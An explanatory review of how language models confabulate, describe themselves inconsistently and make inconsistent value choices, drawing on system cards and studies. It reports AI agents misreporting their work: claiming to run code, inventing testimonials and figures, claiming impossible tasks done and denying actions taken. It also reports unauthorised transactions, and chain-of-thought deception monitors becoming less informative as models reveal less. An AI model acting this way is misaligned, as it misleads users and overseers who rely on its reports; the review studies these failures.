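# Confabulation, Unstable Self-Description and Inconsistent Values in Language Models: The Evidence and the Competing Explanations

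## The three patterns and the terms needed to describe them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. These models run ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. Users and researchers keep noticing three odd patterns in their output. The models present invented facts and experiences as real. They describe themselves differently from one conversation to the next, and sometimes within a single one. They also make inconsistent value judgements. Researchers disagree about the causes.

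In an invented exchange, a user planning a holiday asks a chatbot for a walking guide to Lisbon. The chatbot recommends *The Seven Stairways*, a 2014 book by Helena Duarte that does not exist, and adds that it carried the book around the old town last spring. When the user asks how a chatbot can go for a walk, it apologises and says that it is a language model with no experiences or preferences. Two messages later, it mentions that it has always liked Porto better. When the conversation turns to friendship, the chatbot states that honesty matters more than sparing someone's feelings. The user then asks what to tell a friend who has just cooked an awful dinner, and the chatbot advises calling it delicious.

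### What counts as each pattern

The book and the spring walk are confabulations. A confabulation is a false account given as true, with no evidence of intent to deceive, where the speaker lacks the knowledge or memory that the account implies. The term excludes answers such as "I don't know of one", guesses marked as guesses, and stories the user asked for. It also excludes popular myths that a model repeats from its training text. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, describe a model that does this as simply misinformed. NIST, the US government's standards agency, uses the word much more broadly. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the word covers all confidently stated false content, and even output that contradicts the prompt. That definition groups together errors that may have quite different causes.

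A self-description is anything a model says about its identity, history, abilities, inner states or likely behaviour. It is unstable when the same model gives incompatible descriptions and nothing about the model has changed in between, as with "no preferences" and the liking for Porto. A chatbot that says it can search the web after someone has connected it to a search engine is only keeping up with the facts. Stability is also no guarantee of truth. A chatbot that told every user about the same walk in Lisbon would have a perfectly stable self-description, and a false one. (The walk is a confabulation and a self-description at once, so the patterns overlap.)

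Value inconsistency means choices or stated priorities that cannot all follow from one fixed set of values. The clearest example is a model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, since no ranking of the three fits all of those choices. Different answers to different cases are not enough to show inconsistency, because one principle with an exception may cover them all. For example, someone can hold that honesty comes first among friends and still approve of lying to a kidnapper.

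Doctors use the word "syndrome" for a set of signs that recur together and that they can recognise before they know the cause. Sergei Korsakoff described the memory disorder now called Korsakoff syndrome in the 1880s, decades before anyone had isolated thiamine (vitamin B1). Kopelman's *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (2023) includes thiamine depletion in the definition. The three patterns in language models can likewise be recognised in a transcript, but nobody has yet established what produces them. Calling them a syndrome doesn't imply that they have a single cause or that models are ill, though some writers have drafted diagnostic manuals for AI. The word may slightly overstate how closely the patterns are linked, since a model could in principle show one without the others.

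A single sign can have several causes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that false answers look alike whether the model learned from erroneous data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, reasons badly in a systematic way, or answers arbitrarily. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to find the mechanism, which is the internal computation that produces the behaviour. They show that they have found it by changing the computation and seeing the behaviour change.

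### How a model produces text

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, describe how a language model produces text. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, it learns from an enormous amount of text to estimate the probability of each possible next token, given all the earlier ones. To write a sentence, the software picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

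The software usually picks the next token partly by chance, which is called "sampling". Suppose the text so far is "*The Seven Stairways* came out in", and the model gives 2014 a probability of 50%, 2011 30% and 2016 20%. The software draws one of the three according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. Low values keep mostly to the likeliest ones, while high values bring more variety and, as de Boer and colleagues note, more risk of error. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so that they total 100%, which raises 2014 from 50% to about 66%. Whichever year is drawn, the reader sees it stated as fact, with no sign that the model also gave the other years a substantial probability.

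Pre-training alone yields a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question from a web forum, it may answer or add more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, and much of it relies on human feedback about which answers are useful, accurate and harmless. A persona is a character that a model can speak as, and the Assistant is the persona that post-training makes the default. A company that builds a product on the model can shape this persona further with a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users often cannot see. The prompt may give the chatbot a name, a job and some rules.

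The model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed during a conversation. A chatbot therefore carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the surrounding software saves notes and feeds them back in, as some products now do.

While it processes text, a model also computes a second, temporary set of numbers, called activations, which vary with the input. Researchers can read and alter them. In a typical experiment, they average a model's activations on cheerful text and on gloomy text, then subtract the gloomy average from the cheerful one. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that they treat as a direction. They then steer the model by replacing its activations *h* with *h* + *αv* as it writes, where *α* sets the strength of the change. If adding the direction makes the text cheerful and subtracting it makes the text gloomy, that is evidence that the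 direction helps produce the tone and is not merely correlated with it.

### Where the word "confabulation" comes from

Confabulation was a medical term for about a century before anyone applied it to chatbots. Moscovitch's *Confabulation* includes a 1987 interview with HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread frontal lobe damage. HW said that he had been married for about four months and had four children, the eldest of them 32. He laughed and said, "Not bad for 4 months!" When the interviewer asked how this was possible, he said that he and his wife had adopted the children. His records showed that he had been married for more than thirty years. Moscovitch calls this "honest lying" because the patient typically does not intend to deceive and does not notice that the story is false. HW's claim about the length of his marriage was a primary confabulation. The adoption story was a secondary one,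 which he seems to have produced to reconcile that claim with having grown-up children.

Clinicians have long suspected that there is more than one kind of confabulation. The review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the idea from Korsakoff's amnesic patients to Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 distinguished dream-like, spontaneous confabulation from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. In 1987 Michael Kopelman, a British neuropsychiatrist, introduced the terms usually used today. Provoked confabulation is a response to a direct question or a memory test, while spontaneous confabulation needs no outside prompt. The spontaneous kind can be severe. One of Kopelman's later patients, a man in a London hospital in the early 2000s, believed that the year was 1976 and told the staff that his brother had emigrated, although the brother was visiting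 him every week.

Researchers disagree about whether spontaneous and provoked confabulation are two disorders or two degrees of one. Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, studied 16 amnesic patients. They classed patients as spontaneous confabulators if they ever acted on their confabulations, and measured provoked confabulation by counting the wrong items patients gave in a verbal learning test. Each kind could occur without the other, so they concluded that the two were different disorders. Many authors still use Kopelman's division, according to Psychiatric Times, but some deny that it marks distinct types.

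Chatbots mostly answer questions, so most of their confabulations look like the provoked kind. The spring walk in Lisbon is harder to classify, because the user asked for a book and the chatbot added a holiday memory. *The Character of Confabulation* turns Kopelman's two types into measurements for a small language model.

### The dispute over the word

The more common name for a model's inventions is "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and that a language model has no sensory experiences. It makes things up, which is much closer to what HW did. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), an early blog post, made the same case by comparing chatbots with amnesic patients. De Boer and colleagues agree about text models but keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition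 systems, which have an audio signal to misinterpret and sometimes transcribe words from silence or background noise. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, object instead that the word stigmatises people who hallucinate, and prefer "AI misinformation".

Other writers reject both words. Von Csefalvay (2025), in *Just noise in the neurons*, thinks that both imply a pathology where there is none. On this view, a model that outputs a false sentence is producing probable text, as it always does, and the right word for the result is "wrong". Pantsar and Fabry object in more detail to "confabulation". They say that clinicians disagree about what it means. Narrowing it to false memories does not help, because a person who confabulates in that sense seems to remember an event from their own past, and a chatbot has no such past. Human confabulation also helps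 people make sense of their own lives, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do this.

These objections work well against anyone who uses the word as an explanation. Moscovitch rejects the claim, often made by the word's defenders about both models and patients, that confabulation fills gaps in memory. He argues that gap-filling cannot account for primary confabulation because it does not explain why HW said four months. He proposes instead that patients search their memory badly and then fail to check what they retrieve. So even in the clinic, the word does not imply an agreed mechanism. It works better as a description of behaviour, which is all de Boer and colleagues claim for it. They say that models and patients behave in ways that look alike to an observer, but that the underlying processes differ. "Wrong" is a safer word, but it does not distinguish the misprinted date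 from the book that never existed.

Researchers who do adopt the word test for it in nearly opposite ways. Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for confident answers that stay wrong under every rewording and every sampling setting they try. If any variation produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", a label that would cover the sotorasib error. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. The clinical sense requires neither test, since HW would have been confabulating whether or not he said "four months" every time.

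### Telling error, confabulation, lying and role-play apart

If the sentence "Helena Duarte published *The Seven Stairways* in 2014" is false, a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone what kind of falsehood it is.

If Duarte is a real author and the book came out in 2012, the mistake is most likely an ordinary error. The model had real information about the book, and either it or its source got the year wrong. If nobody can find the book or the author, in the training text or anywhere else, the sentence implies knowledge the model never had. That makes it a confabulation, unless there is evidence of an aim to mislead. The case for confabulation would be stronger if the model named a different author, such as Marta Reis, when asked again in a fresh conversation, but this isn't essential because a model could invent the same author every time.

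Showing that a model is lying takes more evidence, both that it has the truth available and that the falsehood serves some end. Suppose the model normally admits that it knows of no such book, but recommends it whenever the system prompt promises a high score for always recommending something, and goes back to admitting it when the promise is removed. That would look much like lying, and the case would be stronger if the model's activations represented that no such book exists while it was recommending it. A related behaviour is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. As Pantsar and Fabry explain, Frankfurt's liar cares about the truth in order to hide it, whereas the bullshitter does not care either way. Some philosophers think that this describes chatbots best, though Pantsar and Fabry reject it along with the other two metaphors.

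In role-play, someone has asked the model to play a character, such as a bookseller in a novel. If the character claims that a book exists, the model drops the claim when the user steps outside the story and asks whether the book is real. This gets awkward when the request is in a system prompt that the user cannot see. The company knows it asked the model to play a character, but the user may believe the book is real and look for it.

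Outsiders rarely have all of this evidence. They usually can't search the full training text, so they have difficulty proving that a model lacked the knowledge. Finding no evidence of intent to deceive is also weaker than finding evidence that there was no intent, so any conclusion that a model confabulated has to stay open to revision.

### Four things that people call value inconsistency

The simplest form of inconsistency is giving different answers to the same question. A model asked ten times, in identical words, whether honesty or kindness matters more may choose honesty six times and kindness four. Sampling alone can cause this, because the software draws each answer at random from the model's probabilities. If those probabilities stay at 60% and 40%, the model has a weak but steady preference for honesty, so the variation is poor evidence against fixed values.

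When a model changes its answer because a question is reworded, the change is more troubling if it is systematic. Suppose the model picks honesty when honesty is option A, and kindness when kindness is option A. Its choices then follow the order of the options, and a researcher who tried only one order would wrongly conclude that the model values one over the other.

Answers can also vary across deployment contexts, meaning the tasks in which a model makes a choice. A model might weigh two people's interests one way while writing a news article and another way while writing a Reddit post. Some of these differences are reasonable, because a reporter has duties that a forum user does not. A researcher who calls a difference an inconsistency has to argue that nothing relevant to the choice has changed, and people can disagree about what is relevant.

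The last kind is a mismatch between what a model says and what it does, as when the Lisbon chatbot ranked honesty above kindness and then recommended a kind lie. This matters most for models that work as agents, running software and sending messages on someone's behalf, because a stated priority is a poor safeguard if the model does not act on it. When a mismatch occurs, the model's values may conflict, or it may consistently put kindness first and have misreported its priorities, which would make this a case of bad self-description. A researcher cannot tell which from one statement and one action, and needs to see many choices to find out whether they follow a consistent pattern.

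## What has been recorded in deployed models

Most published figures on these patterns come from system cards, the testing reports that developers release with their new models. Outside testers have published a few more, and users have posted many stories. These sources don't all measure the same thing. A tester who tries to provoke a behaviour will see far more of it than someone using the model to plan a holiday, so a model that invents things in 40% of a tester's conversations may rarely do so in ordinary use.

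### Invented actions

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The version it tested could not run code but told testers that it had done so, in one case on its own MacBook Pro. In another conversation, a tester asked for a large prime number, and o3 gave one and described how it had checked it. The number was divisible by 3. When the tester pointed this out, o3 said it had made a copying mistake. This explanation is a secondary confabulation, like HW's story of adopting his children.

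Transluce's staff found the first cases by chatting with o3, then used another AI model to hold many more conversations designed to draw the behaviour out. This method is good at finding failures but gives little indication of how common they are. OpenAI later described the same behaviour in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), writing that o3 would sometimes make false claims about its actions, report tasks as complete when they weren't, or "fabricate prior experiences".

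thezvi's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* collects user complaints, including one from Peter Wildeford that o3 tried to slip fabricated information into his email drafts. Such reports can't show how often this happens, since people rarely post about the drafts that were fine, but they suggest that the behaviour wasn't confined to tests.

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* examined emails that AI agents from several companies had written to people. Anthropic's Claude Opus claimed that "many teachers are already using it as a daily warm-up activity". Claude Sonnet 3.7 added testimonials from teachers who did not exist, and one agent made up engagement figures. GPT-5 also invented endorsements, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were truthful. The comparison between companies is weak because GPT-5 and Gemini sent only seven emails each.

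The chain of thought behind the made-up engagement figures contained only a short note about including traction metrics "to demonstrate relevance". Because the note gives a purpose for the figures, the case looks less like confabulation and more like lying or bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. The note isn't conclusive, because it doesn't show whether the model had any real figures to disregard.

Agents can also give false accounts of what they have done. According to the blog post *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate*, the testing firm Apollo Research gave a version of GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. One task is a narrow test, but the result is a reason not to assume that each new model will do better than the last. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied an action it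 had taken.

### Missing images and broken tools

In the best-known measurement of confabulation, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. The right response to every question was then to say that the image was missing. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3 instead gave a confident answer 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for situations very much like this one. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. OpenAI found a much smaller gain on AbstentionBench, a more varied collection of unanswerable questions, where GPT-5 recognised 53% of the questions it should have declined, against 44% for o3. The drop from 86.7% to 9% is real, but it probably overstates how much GPT-5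 improved at noticing missing information in general.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported results for GPT-5.2 on two versions of the deleted-image test. GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the time when the prompt demanded a particular format, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of the time when the format was looser. GPT-5.1 had answered about 34% of the time on both versions.

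OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 prioritized following instructions over declining to answer. This accounts for the gap between 88.8% with the strict format and 54% with the loose one. An instruction to reply with only an integer leaves no room for "there is no image", so an integer given under that instruction is a poor example of confabulation. But OpenAI's explanation does not account for the 54%, which is still well above GPT-5.1's rate with the same loose format.

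OpenAI ran similar tests with a web browsing tool that returned only errors and with impossible coding tasks. It also estimated how often its models misled people in real ChatGPT conversations. The table gives the rates for the reasoning version of each model, and lower is better.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted images | 87% | 9% | 34% | 89% strict format, 54% loose |
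| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

Part of the jump from 9% to 34% for deleted images may come from a change in counting. For GPT-5, OpenAI counted only replies that a grader classed as deceptive, while for GPT-5.2 it counted any attempt at an answer. The rise in the coding row is also less alarming than it looks. When the task did not match the code provided, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole missing program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model wasn't claiming success without trying.

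Only the last row covers ordinary use. For it, OpenAI had another model read the chains of thought from a large sample of conversations and flag those in which the reply misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI tested this monitor on conversations already labeled deceptive or honest. It caught 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of its flags were correct. The 81% figure may not hold in ordinary traffic, where deception is rarer and false alarms can make up a larger share of the flags.

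Even a perfect monitor of this kind would not measure confabulation. OpenAI's "deception" category includes overconfidence and failing to cite sources when told to, as well as made-up facts and tool results. It may also miss some confabulations. If a model invents a book in its chain of thought and then recommends it in its reply, the reply accurately represents the model's reasoning. The 1.6% figure for GPT-5.2 is best read as a rough measure of how often its replies have problems in this broad category.

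The record is harder to follow for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has no deleted-image result in its safety section. Instead, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply, and labelled the new replies for deceptive behaviour. This test is closer to everyday use, but GPT-5.4 was continuing conversations that an older model had shaped.

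OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. These are large relative improvements, but a fourfold drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions against deception that its own products include, so the rates in those products may be lower.

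### Wrong answers to factual questions

Tests of general knowledge measure more broadly how often a model states something false when it could have said that it didn't know. Their results appear contradictory because the reported percentages have different denominators.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. On AA-Omniscience, an independent test, it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model answered wrongly or declined. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, without web access, answered 55% of SimpleQA correctly and 40% wrongly, which leaves 5% declined. Its hallucination rate is therefore 40% by the first definition and 89% (40/45) by the second.

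The second definition is useful because it measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't have the right answer. By that standard, GPT-5 nearly always guessed. The smaller GPT-5 mini got only 22% right but also only 26% wrong, so it declined about half the questions and scores 33% on the second definition. The older o4-mini had nearly the same accuracy, 24%, but got 75% wrong. The two small models differ almost entirely in how often they declined to answer, which suggests that a model's knowledge and its tendency to guess can change separately.

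Larger models from 2026 still guessed often on this kind of test. Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 shows 50% knowledge accuracy but 89% hallucination rate* reports the model's AA-Omniscience scores, which imply that it answered about 44% of all the questions wrongly and declined about 6%. *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate* gives a hallucination rate of 86% for its successor.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, behaved quite differently on a multilingual test of facts. According to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card, it gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time and answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time. If the rest of its answers were correct, its hallucination rate would be about 18% under the AA-Omniscience definition. The two tests used different questions, so these rates don't allow a fair comparison between companies. Despite its caution about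 facts, the model was still sometimes open to suggestion. When a question rested on a false premise, it failed to respond honestly 20% of the time.

Hallucination rates are lower when models can search the web. OpenAI reported a rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 with browsing in five areas, including law, finance and current events. That rate is calculated over individual claims, most of which are easy, while knowledge tests consist of hard questions. The low rate and the higher rates on those tests can therefore both be accurate, and a user's risk depends on what they ask and whether the model looks it up.

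OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the error rates don't apply to normal use.

None of these tests separates confabulation from ordinary error, so the knowledge tests set only an upper limit on how much a model confabulated on those questions.

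### The shopkeeper in the blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports a well-known case of unstable self-description. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and messaged customers. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. It later claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

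The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then sent several emails to Anthropic's security staff. It later wrote in its notes that it had met with them and been told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. This meeting also never took place. After that Claudius went back to running the shop.

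Nobody had asked Claudius to play a human or tell a story about itself, so the episode is much closer to Kopelman's spontaneous confabulation than an answer to a test question is. It also fits the definition of instability, since Claudius described itself as an AI both before and after the episode. Anthropic could not say why the episode began or ended. This was a single episode in one long-running agent that staff were watching closely, and nobody knows how many similar episodes in other agents have gone unnoticed.

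### Invented autobiographies

*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) measured how often a real model invents experiences like the Lisbon chatbot's spring walk. Chen gave a reasoning model messages in which a user shared a personal experience and asked for a response in kind. The model invented a past for itself on about 40% of turns. It described pets, a recent breakup and a working-class childhood with a particular mother. In one example, a model says it understands because it volunteered on a youth crisis line.

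Chen's first attempt had found almost none of this. In those conversations the user relied increasingly on the model for support but never invited it to talk about itself. So the 40% applies only to conversations that call for a personal story, and the rate across all conversations must be far lower.

One objection is that stories told on request are not confabulations, and asking the model to respond in kind comes close to requesting a story. Chen tested a related possibility, that the model was only playing a role set by the system prompt. With a plain assistant prompt, the rate was about half as high, at 22%. This doesn't rule out the objection, because the user's messages still invited a reply in kind. But someone who describes caring for a dying parent and asks whether the other person has been through it usually wants a true answer.

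Chen also tried adding a rule stating that the model had no past, and the rate fell from 39% to 1%. An unrelated rule had no such effect, so the drop came from the content of the first rule. The result also shows that the model could respond to these messages without making anything up.

The invented pasts appeared in the model's chain of thought on 39% of turns and in its replies on 36%. Chen concludes that the model was not hiding anything in its reasoning. Because the stories appear in both places, a monitor looking for mismatches between reasoning and reply could easily miss them. Chen still calls the behaviour deception because a model has no autobiography, so any first-person past must be fabricated. That argument shows that the stories are false, but it doesn't show that the model was lying. A chain of thought that noted the absence of a past and then planned to claim one would have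 been evidence of lying.

The same study recorded a subtler instability in how a model presents its relationship with the user. Chen rated this on a 100-point scale. At one end, the model points the user towards friends and family, and at the other it presents itself as the only one who understands them. Chen used system prompts to establish one stance or the other, replaced them with a generic prompt, and continued both conversations with identical neutral messages. The two stances stayed about 60 points apart. The models were small ones that anyone can download, not the large ones behind the major chatbots, but the result suggests that one model can treat users quite differently under the same current instructions, because of what came earlier in the conversation. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a wider movement of this kind, away from the default Assistant.

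### Chatbots in therapy

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. Over several weeks they asked the chatbots questions a therapist might ask a new client, about early years, fears and relationships, and then gave them standard psychological questionnaires. Grok and especially Gemini produced consistent life stories in which pre-training was a chaotic childhood spent taking in the internet, the people who did post-training were strict parents, and safety testing was abuse. Claude declined to play the client.

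These stories are harder to classify than the crisis line or the MacBook. The models did go through pre-training, post-training and adversarial testing, so the outline is true. The stories add suffering, and there is no record to check that against. The researchers had also cast the models as clients, so the models may have been role-playing. The questionnaires are better evidence about stability. When asked one item at a time, the models often scored in ranges that would concern a clinician. When given a whole questionnaire at once, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised it and gave answers that indicated few symptoms. Because the self-descriptions changed with the way the questions were presented, they are a poor guide to anything lasting inside the model.

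For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview system card, an outside psychiatrist spent about twenty hours interviewing the model, using a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and inner conflicts. *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?* (Fukui, 2026) reports that the psychiatrist found a relatively healthy personality with exaggerated worry and compulsive compliance, and only mild signs of an unstable identity. One of the two main conflicts was over whether the model's experience was "real or made".

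Anthropic also counted psychological defences, such as denial and rationalisation, in replies to 400 prompts written to provoke them. Another Claude model scored the replies. Mythos Preview showed a defence in 2% of them, down from 15% for Claude Opus 4. This could mean that newer models are less defensive, or equally that post-training has taught them to write in a more open style. The scoring would not distinguish between these explanations.

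Fukui, a psychiatrist, doesn't dispute the observations but objects that they depend on the school of psychiatry Anthropic chose. A cognitive-behavioural therapist might describe what the psychodynamic report calls a compulsion to perform as a belief that one's worth depends on competence, and the two descriptions lead to different questions. He also points out that a clinician interpreting a patient's account normally has other sources to compare it with. HW's doctors had his records, but there are no such records to show whether Claude worries. I suspect this second objection is more serious.

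 A different school would redescribe the same interviews, but it would still have only the interviews to go on.

### Inconsistent preferences

Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, reported inconsistent preferences in the same model, Claude Mythos Preview. This is one of the few reports of value inconsistency in a released system. The finding does not contradict the psychiatrist's description of a fairly well-organised personality, since a model can have a steady manner and still make inconsistent choices. It would be stronger evidence about the model's values if the preferences still conflicted after repeated sampling and rewording.

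Tests with other purposes also provide evidence. When GPT-5.2 was asked about deleted images, two things its makers wanted, obedience and honesty about missing information, conflicted. A fixed rule that instructions always come first would explain why the model answered more often when the format was strict, but not why, with a looser format, it sometimes admitted that the image was missing and sometimes did not. Differences between the questions might explain that, or the model may have no firm priority in those cases.

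OpenAI also tested whether its agents would take unauthorised actions in realistic office software. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38% of the relevant tests. The rate fell to 7.4% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. GPT-6 Astra's rate changed much less, from 6.8% to 4.3%. A model with a settled priority on getting permission should need little reminding, and by that measure Astra looks steadier than Sol. But the policy also gave the models new information about which actions needed approval, so some change in behaviour was reasonable. OpenAI also made the tasks deliberately confusing, and some of the unauthorised transactions may have been misunderstandings.

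### How far the counts can be trusted

Confabulation is by far the best measured of the three patterns, but most of the measurements come from the companies that make the models. These companies also keep changing their tests, so no single series of figures runs from o3 to GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any setting for how long the model reasons. A user on another setting may get worse results. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that Astra's system card does not always explain its evaluations properly.

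Monitoring real conversations could fill some of these gaps, but it relies on chains of thought that reveal what went wrong. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If this trend continues, a falling rate of flagged replies will become harder to interpret, because it could come from better behaviour or less revealing reasoning.

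For self-description, Chen's 40% comes from a count with controls, but it covers only one kind of conversation and one model. The shopkeeper case is an anecdote, though unusually well documented, and the therapy sessions are closer to case studies than to a survey. Models also often misstate which version they are, which is much easier to check than a claim about feelings. Value inconsistency is the least documented in everyday use, partly because a user normally sees only a few of a model's choices. Nearly all the large counts come from controlled experiments.

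## The view that models play characters learned from text

Many of the false pasts that models describe sound human. Chen's model described a working-class childhood, o3 described its MacBook, and the shopkeeper Claudius described its blazer. One explanation is that the model writes a chatbot's replies as lines for a character, and that it learned to write characters from text mostly by and about people.

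*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, gave this view its name and collected the evidence for it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not claim the idea as their own. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators of characters. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play is a useful way to understand chatbots, and nostalgebraist, also pseudonymous, took up the idea in 2025.

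### From predicting text to playing a character

On this view, predicting text can require a model to represent the characters in it. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict that ending, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Pre-training includes many passages like this, so a base model learns to simulate a wide variety of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems.

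Marks and colleagues describe pre-training as giving the model a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training on an example reply raises the probability of characters who would give that reply to the same input and lowers the probability of those who wouldn't. The result is still a distribution, so the system prompt, the earlier messages and chance all affect which version of the Assistant a user gets. In their account, predicting what a chatbot will do means asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do.

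The arithmetic behind this is Bayes' rule:

P(character | reply) = P(reply | character) × P(character) / P(reply)

Suppose a model is trained on an example in which a user asks for a simple program and the reply contains a security flaw that it doesn't mention. The table uses invented numbers to show how this example would change the probabilities of three possible Assistants.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of giving this reply | Product | Probability after |
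|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 95% | 1% | 0.0095 | 40% |
| Careless | 4% | 20% | 0.0080 | 34% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 0.0060 | 26% |

The products add up to 0.0235, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. A second example of the same kind would raise the probability of "malicious" to 68%. Real training takes many more steps, each much smaller, but shifts the probabilities in the same direction. All the malicious character's other habits also become more likely, even though nothing in the example mentions harming anyone outside the program.

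Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code. All three characters would probably comply, so the chance of the reply is about the same in every row and the probabilities hardly change. Consistent with this, when researchers train a model on the same insecure code but change the prompts so that the user requests it, a technique they call inoculation prompting, the model does not become broadly malicious. This is good evidence for the view, because it would be hard to explain why the request matters so much if models simply copied the replies they see.

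### How the view explains the three patterns

This view explains invented experiences more easily than the other patterns. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues think that the model draws on human characters when it simulates the Assistant, and sometimes ends up simulating a literal human. Anthropic adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. The Lisbon example fits this view because people who recommend a walking guide online have often done the walks, so a character who recommends one probably has too.

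Models also draw on fictional machines. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4, a private thought about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips. That goal comes from well-known thought experiments about AI takeover, and it's hard to see how post-training would have rewarded it. Since the model had to name a secret goal to finish the sentence, the test shows what source it drew on but gives no reason to think it already had such a goal.

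The view explains less about the invented book, because a knowledgeable travel adviser would recommend a real one. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may simply not know the boiling point. If the Lisbon model knows of no suitable book, the character explains the confident recommendation, but the error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge. The view must therefore be combined with another account of what a model does when it has nothing to retrieve.

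This view makes one prediction about honesty. Developers who want a chatbot to keep its system prompt confidential could train it to reply that it has no system prompt or that it can't discuss the matter. Marks and colleagues predict that training it to give the false reply would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, because the reply is evidence that the Assistant is a character who lies. They do not report an experiment on this.

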